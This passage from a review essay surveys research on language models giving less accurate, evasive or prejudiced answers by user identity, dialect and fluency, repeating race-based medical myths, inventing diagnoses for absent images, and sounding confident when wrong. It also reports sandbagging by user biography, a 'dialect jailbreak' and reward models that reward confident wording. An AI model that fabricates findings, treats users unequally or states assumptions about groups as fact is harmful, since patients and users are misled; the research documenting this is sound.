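A later attempt to reproduce the effect failed. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment with other models and several reasoning tests. Both kinds of biography lowered accuracy by about 1% on average, with no significant difference between them. Sandbagging is therefore not a general behaviour of language models, although particular models may do it with particular biographies.

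### Stated identity, dialect and chat history

The results for Claude may not apply to real users. People rarely introduce themselves before asking a factual question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their model-generated biographies can be caricatures. They also chose countries for which they expected unequal treatment, asked everything in English and observed no real users. They presented the work at a conference in January 2026, but all three models they tested had been released by April 2024. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on the leading closed models of 2026.

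Later studies have instead tested whether it matters how a prompt reveals someone's identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identity with dialect. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, for short completions of 2,219 unfinished sentences based on Wikipedia. Some prompts described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others left out the biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

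Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. The researchers report that dialect cut refusals to almost zero. They call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training.

The counts suggest a less dramatic explanation, because only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt, which is a natural reaction to half a sentence. The user who said he was Black received 630 evasions, and the other two stated identities received an average of 424. Without a biography, prompts in African American English received 116, those in standard English 95 and those in Singaporean English 16. Stating an identity increased evasions for all three users, most of all for the Black user, while African American English did not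 reduce them below the level for standard English.

Haq and Saldías also found that completions were slightly less similar to the Wikipedia text when the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity than when the user stated a white one. Similarity doesn't measure accuracy, because a sentence with the wrong date can be very similar to one with the right date. The clearest differences were in how much the answers disclosed. For questions about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., answers to users with a stated Black or Singaporean identity tended to mention vague "legal trouble", while answers to dialect users mentioned his conviction or time in prison.

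Two other studies suggest that experiments with stated identities exaggerate what most users experience. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled age, gender and race to seven models in six ways. Of 24 comparisons for each signal, group differences were significant in 20 when the user stated the trait, nine when the prompt contained a real person's chat history, and only one when the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a name. One task tested factual accuracy by having the models judge whether 500 medical claims were true. In this task, group differences appeared in 6 of 18 combinations of signal and trait, and accuracy could be more than five points lower for non-binary users than for men. The study did not test education or fluency.

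Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) included a more recent closed model, GPT-5.2, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked for medical, legal and salary advice, and signalled race and gender through names, dialect, chat histories and explicit labels. Names and chat histories produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced differences, but not always in the same direction. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. The researchers measured how the advice shifted but did not assess whether it was false.

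In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put real chat histories before identical questions. In some subject areas, the answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B showed statistically significant differences by the user's race or gender on more than half of the questions. But with thousands of conversations, even a small shift can be statistically significant, and the largest average salary gap was just over $400. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain. On a factual question, a shift towards "yes" for one group must change that group's chance of a false answer. But they checked the answers only for consistency, so the results do not show which group got more false answers.

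### Fluency and errors in the prompt

People's writing may show that they are not native speakers, even if they never mention where they come from. To find out which features of non-native English matter, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese-language requests for writing help into English of varying quality. They set levels from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Their dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts. They tested 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a sample of 5,000 prompts.

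Weak organisation and limited vocabulary carried over from the prompts to the replies, but spelling and grammar mistakes did not. A person who asks a chatbot for help with an email may therefore get a message with correct spelling and grammar that is poorly organised.

Spelling and punctuation still affected the overall quality of the replies, which another model judged on a five-point scale. Each one-point improvement in a feature of the prompt went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points. The gains were larger for content and mechanics than for vocabulary and grammar. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 0.21 points.

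The effect of content is hard to interpret as unequal treatment. At the lowest level, the translating model was told to make the ideas vague or off-topic, and a vague request will get a worse reply whoever writes it. Among requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly lower quality. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's scores (a correlation of 0.55).

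FABLE shows a poorer service, but it provides no direct evidence about false statements and so does not show a higher p(false) in the expected-loss formula. Its tasks include stories, summaries and personal messages, and a reply can score badly because it is dull or disorganised without containing anything false.

### Chatbots that remember their users

Memory features make the biography experiment more realistic. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can store details about a user and draw on them in later conversations, although users can review and delete them. If someone mentions leaving school at 14, that fact might therefore be in the prompt when they ask about a medicine months later.

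There is some evidence that stored user profiles lower accuracy, but it comes from questions about feelings, not facts. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models advantaged or disadvantaged user profiles and asked them how people in short scenarios would feel. The scenarios were about other people, so the profile should not have mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one, so most of its loss came from having any profile. Disadvantage mattered more for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 78.6%, 76.0% and 70.8% in the same order. Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged profiles than with advantaged ones.

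*DRIFTLENS*, a later study by the same group (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that every kind of stored trait changed the values the models appealed to in their reasoning. Being transgender or disabled generally had the strongest effects, while education was among the weaker ones. The questions had no single right answer, so these changes cannot count as errors.

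Evidence from real accounts is scarce. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 800 Americans to put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini while logged in. Two were multiple-choice questions on college medicine, and the answers varied more across these accounts than when the researchers queried the same models without user history. On one of the two, different users received all four answers, only one of which was right. The researchers chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the result shows that a user's account can affect whether an answer is true, but not how often this happens or to whom.

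## False claims about groups stated as fact

A model can also give every user the same false claim about a group. Sometimes it repeats a false claim that is common in its training text. At other times it lacks evidence about a particular person and relies on an assumption about that person's group. More documentation would not stop a model from repeating common false claims, because the documents themselves are wrong. The proof by Kalai and colleagues does not cover this problem because it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

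### Withdrawn formulas and old myths

The clearest examples of repeated false claims come from medicine, where textbooks long treated race as a biological variable. Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, and the usual justification was that Black people have more muscle. If a white patient's estimate is 18 millilitres a minute, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level gets 20.9. American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so only the white patient qualifies.

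In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula for estimating kidney function that did not include race. The studies behind the old formula had found an average difference between Black patients and others, but race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual patient's muscle mass or kidney function. The race adjustment also made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their care.

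Lung tests had a similar adjustment. Doctors compare how much air a patient can blow out with the norm for people of the same age, height and sex, and American software commonly lowered that norm by 10% to 15% for Black patients. If the unadjusted norm is 4 litres, a patient who blows out 3 litres is at 75% of it, which many doctors would treat as reduced. If the norm is lowered by 15%, to 3.4 litres, the same patient is at 88% and seems healthy. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral norms in 2023, partly because the lower norm could hide disease caused by pollution or poverty.

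*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots still repeated false medical claims about race. ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude each answered nine questions five times, and two physicians checked each model's 45 answers. All four models made errors about kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness, which does not differ between Black and white people. All four correctly answered that white people do not have larger brains than Black people. GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds every time, while Claude sometimes claimed a biological difference.

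The kidney error appeared whether or not the question mentioned race, but the lung error appeared only when the question was about a Black man or woman. A Black patient who mentioned race in the hope of a more suitable answer could therefore have received a worse one. Some answers contained equations the models had made up, so the same reply can repeat an existing error and invent a new one.

Omiye and colleagues suggest that human ratings during post-training may have corrected the best-known myths. This would explain the good answers about brain size, since raters would recognise the notorious racist claim about it. Few raters would know about lung norms, and the thoracic society published its recommendation in the same year as the test, probably too late to be in the models' training text. The errors often appeared in only some of the five runs, so the study shows that these models could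 produce them but gives only a rough idea of how often.

These beliefs are also common among people who practise medicine. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, compared Gemini Pro and GPT-4 with 222 medical students and residents from a 2016 study. The models rated the same 15 statements about race and biology as the trainees had, 11 of them false. Deb and Rodman counted a false belief whenever a false statement was rated "possibly true" or higher. The rate was 24% for Gemini Pro, 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. The difference between GPT-4 and the trainees was not statistically significant, so a patient might have done no worse with GPT-4 than with a junior doctor, but clearly worse with Gemini Pro.

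The trainees and models also rated the pain of a Black and a white patient, and overall their ratings did not differ significantly by race. But raters who held more false beliefs were less likely to give the Black patient a high pain rating, and this was equally true of people and models. The size of this effect is very uncertain (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64).

### Diagnoses for missing images

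A model has the most to invent when it has no evidence. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), a test of medical models, GPT-5 and several others chose a diagnosis even after the researchers removed the image, while GPT-4o consistently abstained. In *Hearsay* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, Vohra asked whether such inventions depend on who the patient is.

Vohra told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that a message came with one image, but attached none. The models had to describe a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a mole and enter a diagnosis in a form, though they could leave the diagnosis blank. Some prompts said nothing about the patient. Others began with the patient's age, sex and race, in 12 combinations, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man". Vohra ran each prompt 100 times on each model, which gave 11,700 answers.

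The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases on average, according to the university's own summary, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). The rates in Vohra's paper imply that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis about half the time, Claude about 4% of the time and Gemini hardly ever. The table gives the most common invented diagnosis for chest X-rays and its share of the 100 answers.

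| Stated patient | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | always refused | pneumonia, 7% |
| White man, 32 | always refused | collapsed lung, 54% |
| White woman, 32 | always refused | sarcoidosis, 53% |
| Black man, 32 | sarcoidosis, 43% | sarcoidosis, 77% |
| Black woman, 32 | sarcoidosis, 13% | sarcoidosis, 77% |
| White man, 65 | always refused | chronic obstructive lung disease, 41% |
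| Black man, 65 | always refused | sarcoidosis, 34% |

One of Claude's answers described sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". However, the largest effect in the study involved a 65-year-old white man. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 answers about him, but never diagnosed a mole when the prompt gave no information about the patient. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4's answers in a similar test barely changed.

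Some of these assumptions have a basis in fact. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black American adults. Vohra points out that the experiment cannot separate prejudice in the training text from accurate knowledge of disease rates. But accurate knowledge would not make sarcoidosis the best guess. Sapio cites an estimate of fewer than 200,000 cases in the United States at any time. Even if all the patients were Black, they would be less than 0.5% of the country's more than 40 million Black residents. People who have chest X-rays are more likely to be ill than others, but a normal scan would still be a much better guess.

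Evidence also suggests that models exaggerate real differences between groups. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Sorich and colleagues had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of American patients, each with one of 18 conditions, and compared the patients' race and sex with published statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was too high by 44 percentage points with o3-mini and by 31 points with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study found an excess of 15 points with GPT-4, so reasoning before answering does not seem to have helped.

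Sorich and colleagues mention the innocent explanation that the models may describe a typical patient every time instead of a representative range. In a sample of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 described diseases as "more prevalent in" certain groups but gave no figures. A medical student who practised on these cases would still get a distorted idea of who has each disease. The two models are now old, and the comparison with GPT-4 relies on published results, not a new test with the same prompts.

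### Obesity risk and pain treatment

Newer chatbots also assume that groups differ when the question rules out the usual reasons for a difference. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds had a higher risk of obesity. The prompts said that all other conditions were equal, but most of the chatbots chose the Black or Hispanic child over the white child in most of the six subject areas, such as diet and sleep. When both children had the same risk factor, the chatbots chose the poorer child over the richer one in 40 of 42 comparisons.

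American statistics do show more obesity among Black and Hispanic children, and the question "Which child?" prompts the model to choose one. But if diet, income and neighbourhood are equal, most of the known reasons for that difference are gone, so the answer implies that race itself makes a child more likely to become obese. When the comparison was between urban and rural children, Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, although all the prompts were in English. This suggests that such answers come from different national patterns, which the models had probably learned and then applied to a child about whom they had almost no information.

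A study of pain treatment had more reassuring results. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* The models read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend opioids. Young and Matthews changed only the patient's race and sex, either stated or suggested by a name, and compared each patient with a white man. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

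The pain ratings are strong evidence of equal treatment in this task, because the study could have detected even small gaps. In the 50 cases written by a clinician, no group's average rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.17 points. Six differences were significant under a looser correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. The opioid results are less certain, because for 9 of 238 comparisons the data could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. Differences between models were much larger. The share of answers recommending the high dose for the white man ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

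The study also shows how easily an audit can mistake the effect of a single name for bias against a group. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but most of this difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for white men. If the study had used only that name, it might have reported a bias against white men.

Young and Matthews did not register their analysis in advance, allowed only short structured answers and tested smaller commercial models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A model could treat patients equally in this task and still make false statements about race. Neither this study nor the one on obesity repeated the questions about kidney and lung formulas, so they do not show whether current models still give the old answers. Bias may also affect groups that an audit of race and sex leaves out. Young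 and Matthews cite a study of emergency triage in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

### Transgender patients and disabled people

Models can make medically false assumptions about transgender patients. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) had seven models assign medical appointments in English and Spanish, choosing each time between a transgender and a cisgender patient (one whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health care.

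When the researchers asked for reasons, Llama 3 70B justified passing over a transgender patient for a transvaginal ultrasound by claiming that gender-affirming care had removed the need for one. International standards of care recommend screening for transgender people who still have the relevant organs. The model had no information that this patient's organs were missing, so it stated an assumption about transgender people as a medical fact about this patient.

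Hirsch and colleagues do not report how often models gave false reasons, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice. The format also forced the models to choose between two patients, often based only on identity. When the researchers added symptoms of equal urgency for both patients, the gaps narrowed but did not close. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

The evidence on disability covers everyday advice as well as medicine. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) wrote 234 questions, such as how parents can support a child's education at home, and nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability. They put all the questions to 21 models, and another model scored the answers. Depending on the model, the answers to 23% to 57% of the questions that mentioned a disability scored at least 5% lower than the answers to the original questions. The figure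 was 49% for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some of the errors were basic. Llama 3.1 8B suggested Braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments, and wheelchair access for people with visual impairments. It seems to have drawn on a general idea of disability instead of the needs of the people in the question.

These percentages, however, overstate the factual problem. They count only the answers that got worse, and random variation would make some answers worse even if the average stayed the same. The judge scored clarity, completeness and relevance as well as accuracy, and a question about a particular disability may be harder to answer well. For Llama 3.1 8B, Panda and colleagues did find a statistically significant drop in the average score on questions about visual impairment.

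### Nationality, religion and Google's AI Overviews

In August 2026, many people saw assumptions about groups in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) puts the feature's reach at more than two billion users, some of whom may not realise that AI wrote the answers.

The searches began with words such as "I'm alone with", followed by a nationality or religion. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported on 20 August that a search about an African led to advice about locked doors and emergency services. Three days later, a French comedian posted a video comparing the answers about an Italian and an Algerian. According to *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026), the answer about the Italian advised the user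 to enjoy Italian charm and trust their intuition. The answer about the Algerian gave police numbers in its second sentence, in case the user felt in danger.

In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026), a researcher in information retrieval, reproduced a hostile answer about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus, though other users got such answers about other religions. Mitra suggests that results vary by place, time and user, and perhaps also because the system picks randomly among possible answers. Hajdari (2026) reports in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* that a search about a Haitian produced a reply that nationality made no difference. Google said the results were "not what they should be", and by 26 August the same searches no longer produced them.

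These reports show that the answers occurred, but not how often. The answers are also hard to call false, because advice to phone the police if you are in danger is sound whoever is present. They are prejudiced because they give this advice about an Algerian but not about an Italian, and someone who searches only once doesn't see the difference.

Saliou repeated the test on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for the French news site Next. All three presented "gitans", a French word for Roma people, as dangerous, though ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when asked a direct question. This was a journalist's test, not a controlled study.

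Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, measured bias against minorities outside the United States more systematically. They tested 23 models on 270 marginalised and 60 dominant groups from Egypt, 21 other Arab countries, Germany, Britain and the United States. English and German models associated many of the marginalised groups with offensive language more strongly than the dominant groups. Arabic models associated both dominant and marginalised religious and ethnic groups strongly with offensive language, so the minorities did not clearly fare worse in those models.

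The study measured offensive associations, not false claims. A model that lacks information could base an assumption on such an association, but the study did not test this. The same kind of test also found more bias in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

### Why a neutral tone hides prejudice

Most readers can recognise a slur without knowing anything about the subject, because the word itself expresses contempt, but a false medical claim can look exactly like a true one. Sickle cell disease is more common among people with African ancestry, and a sentence saying so has the same form as GPT-4's false statement in 2023 that normal lung function is 10–15% lower in Black people. Because some claims about group differences are true, readers need specialist knowledge to tell which are false. Omiye and colleagues note that not all physicians know the latest guidance, so even a doctor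 may miss a false claim. Patients are even less likely to challenge one, because they trust medical answers.

Technical detail can also make a guess look like evidence. When Claude claimed in 2023 that Black and white people differ in their pain thresholds, it named a receptor, GFRα3, and cited unnamed "studies". In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), GPT-5 mini received a blank image in place of a heart trace and reported "bradycardia with atrial rate faster than ventricular escape". A reader who sees only the report cannot tell that there was no trace. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for children, found that Google's AI answers presented right and wrong information with the same confidence and gave forum posts as much authority as medical institutions.

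In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers in Vohra's experiment, the explanation included a warning that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained melanoma. A person who read the explanation would probably discount the diagnosis, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would record it without the warning.

Developers who check only for offensive language will miss claims like these. In the obesity study, two physicians found no stigmatising language in any of 126 chatbot answers to questions that did not mention race or income. But the same chatbots' assessments of otherwise identical children varied with race and income. Asking models directly about prejudice is no better as a test. Every model in the study by Hirsch and colleagues answered that transgender and cisgender patients deserve equal treatment, but most then allocated appointments unequally.

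## Why false answers sound expert and are believed

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so they can seldom judge the reply by its content. They judge it partly by how it reads, and they may believe a false reply because it sounds expert. This illusion of expertise increases the share of false answers that people believe and act on, which is the second factor in the expected-loss formula.

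*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) calls grammatical language a "credibility hack", because readers assume that text that reads like an expert's writing reflects an expert's knowledge. This assumption is often right when a person wrote the text, since someone who can write a clear paragraph about kidney disease has probably studied it. But a language model can write an equally clear paragraph that is false. Norman and colleagues include tone in their definition of a hallucination, which covers only statements without "qualifying language", but they did not test how readers respond to tone.

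Besides fluency, readers may trust an answer because of its specific details, technical terms, length, explanations, citations, words such as "definitely", or the name of the organisation that hosts the chatbot. Researchers have tested some of these cues much better than others. The effect of fluency is hard to isolate because nearly all model answers are fluent.

### How post-training rewards an expert style

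*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes how developers often adjust a language model in three steps. They first train it on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters often prefer a confident answer with a small error to an accurate but hedged one, so the language model learns to sound sure.

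Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured some of these preferences. They give the usual formula that connects reward scores to human choices:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B. In 2,500 comparisons from a common training set, when only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. To reproduce this rate from the format alone, a reward model would have to score answers with lists about 0.64 points higher, whether or not they were true. The language model could then raise its scores by using lists in nearly every answer, even though people preferred them only about two-thirds of the time.

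Reward models can also exaggerate human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, then compared the choices of four reward models with those of human judges. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models favoured technical terms much more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested them. They also favoured vague answers, perhaps because vague claims are harder to prove wrong. Across all five features, people slightly disliked the versions with the added feature, so raters' taste explains only part of the problem.

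*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that post-training greatly amplified a slight human preference for long answers. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models and found that only the oldest clearly favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so strongly that they scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

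All five reward models still scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding such a phrase to the right answer reduced their accuracy in picking it by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for leaving out expressions of uncertainty, even when its answer was wrong.

### What models know and what readers perceive

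Chatbots do not signal doubt, as Kidd and Birhane remark, but experiments show that the models have information about their own uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers.

For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option. For short answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people saw the answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the internal confidence.

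The researchers measured the calibration gap with a standard formula:

error = Σ (n/N) · |average confidence − share correct|

The sum runs over groups of answers with similar confidence, n is the number of answers in a group, and N is the total number of answers. If readers are 90% confident on average in a group of answers, but only 60% of those answers are right, that group's error is 30 percentage points. Readers' error was much larger than the models' in all three tests. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

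The second measure, the discrimination gap, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
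| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal confidence therefore gave usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached readers. The information was also imperfect. At 0.75, a model gives the wrong answer more confidence in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so some false answers also come with high internal confidence.

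The calibration gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers who expected the models' normal accuracy would have seemed overconfident. That expectation can't explain the discrimination gap, because raising every estimate by the same amount doesn't change which answers readers trust more.

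In a second experiment with 179 other people, the researchers varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Readers were most confident when an answer began with "I am sure", less confident when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident still when it began with "I am not sure", so they evidently understood expressions of doubt.

Longer explanations also made readers more confident. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The data were 25 times more likely if long explanations raised confidence than if they made no difference. But the extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

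Even clear incentives may not make a model express uncertainty. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain. The models almost never did, even when abstaining every time would have scored better. Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence depends more on how firmly the model has settled on an answer than on whether the answer is right. Developers can change how often models abstain, however, as shown by the OpenAI model that declined to answer about half the questions on a factual test.

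### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation could help readers find an error or make the error more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in nine.

The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional chatbot, which was right on four and wrong on four. Its replies included an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

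| Reply contained | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But people accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers even when the chatbot gave no explanation. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers were already plausible. Expert-sounding wording explains only a small part of the agreement in this experiment.

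Explanations also helped somewhat on average. Across right and wrong replies, people answered 44.5% of the questions correctly with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. Explanations did harm mainly when the chatbot was wrong, which matters most for people whose questions models often get wrong.

Readers found explanations of false answers about as convincing as explanations of true ones. When answers came without sources, readers rated the justification for a wrong answer 2.8 out of 7 if it had no explanation and 5.5 if it had one. They gave right answers almost the same ratings. The share of readers who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer also fell from 65% to 28% when the answer included an explanation. This fits Kidd and Birhane's premise that an answer can end a person's curiosity whether or not it is true.

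Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong and provided sources, people answered correctly in 37% of the cases where they clicked and 24% of those where they didn't. People who click may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Sources also made people more confident in their own answers when the chatbot was wrong. The experiment used only real, relevant sources. An invented citation would seem just as authoritative but give the reader no way to find the error.

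Three of the 12 false explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three explanations were contradictory, differences between the questions may have affected this result. Even so, people accepted most of the contradictory answers, which they could have rejected with simple arithmetic or careful reading.

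Some models produce reasoning before they answer, and a smaller study tested whether seeing it makes people more likely to accept the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. A group of 25 who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for a group of 25 who saw only the answers. Both groups accepted about 54% of the wrong answers.

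Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is persuasive but not informative. Their figures do not clearly support this, because the reasoning increased acceptance of right answers without a similar increase for wrong ones. A one-sided explanation written after the answer increased acceptance of wrong answers to about 58%, but with so few participants, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

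### Medical answers that seem as good as a doctor's

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, compared GPT-3's answers with those of doctors on HealthTap, a website where people ask doctors medical questions. Four doctors rated GPT-3's answers to 150 questions, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers. The scores in the table run from 1 to 5.

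| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The low-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers did not differ significantly in how valid or trustworthy people found them, or in how willing people were to follow them. The low-accuracy answers were significantly easier to understand, which may be why they did so well. Many of the doctors had written hurried notes with abbreviations and typing errors. All three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words, so length does not explain the result.

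The experiment is better evidence that readers barely distinguish good medical answers from doubtful ones than that they trust a bad model as much as a good doctor. An answer could count as low accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" accurate, so some low-accuracy answers may not have been false. These physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy.

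A cautious tone can also mislead. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". A patient could take that hedge for an expert's careful judgement, even though it leaves open a treatment the doctor had ruled out.

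### Confident wording in four languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), the researchers combined models' errors with readers' behaviour in one formula:

overreliance risk = p(wrong, given confident wording) × p(reader relies, given confident wording)

The first factor is the share of confidently worded answers that are wrong. The second is how often readers rely on confidently worded answers, which averaged 65.42% across English, French, German and Japanese. If, hypothetically, 15% of confidently worded answers were wrong, readers would rely on a wrong answer in about ten of every 100 (0.15 × 0.6542 ≈ 0.10).

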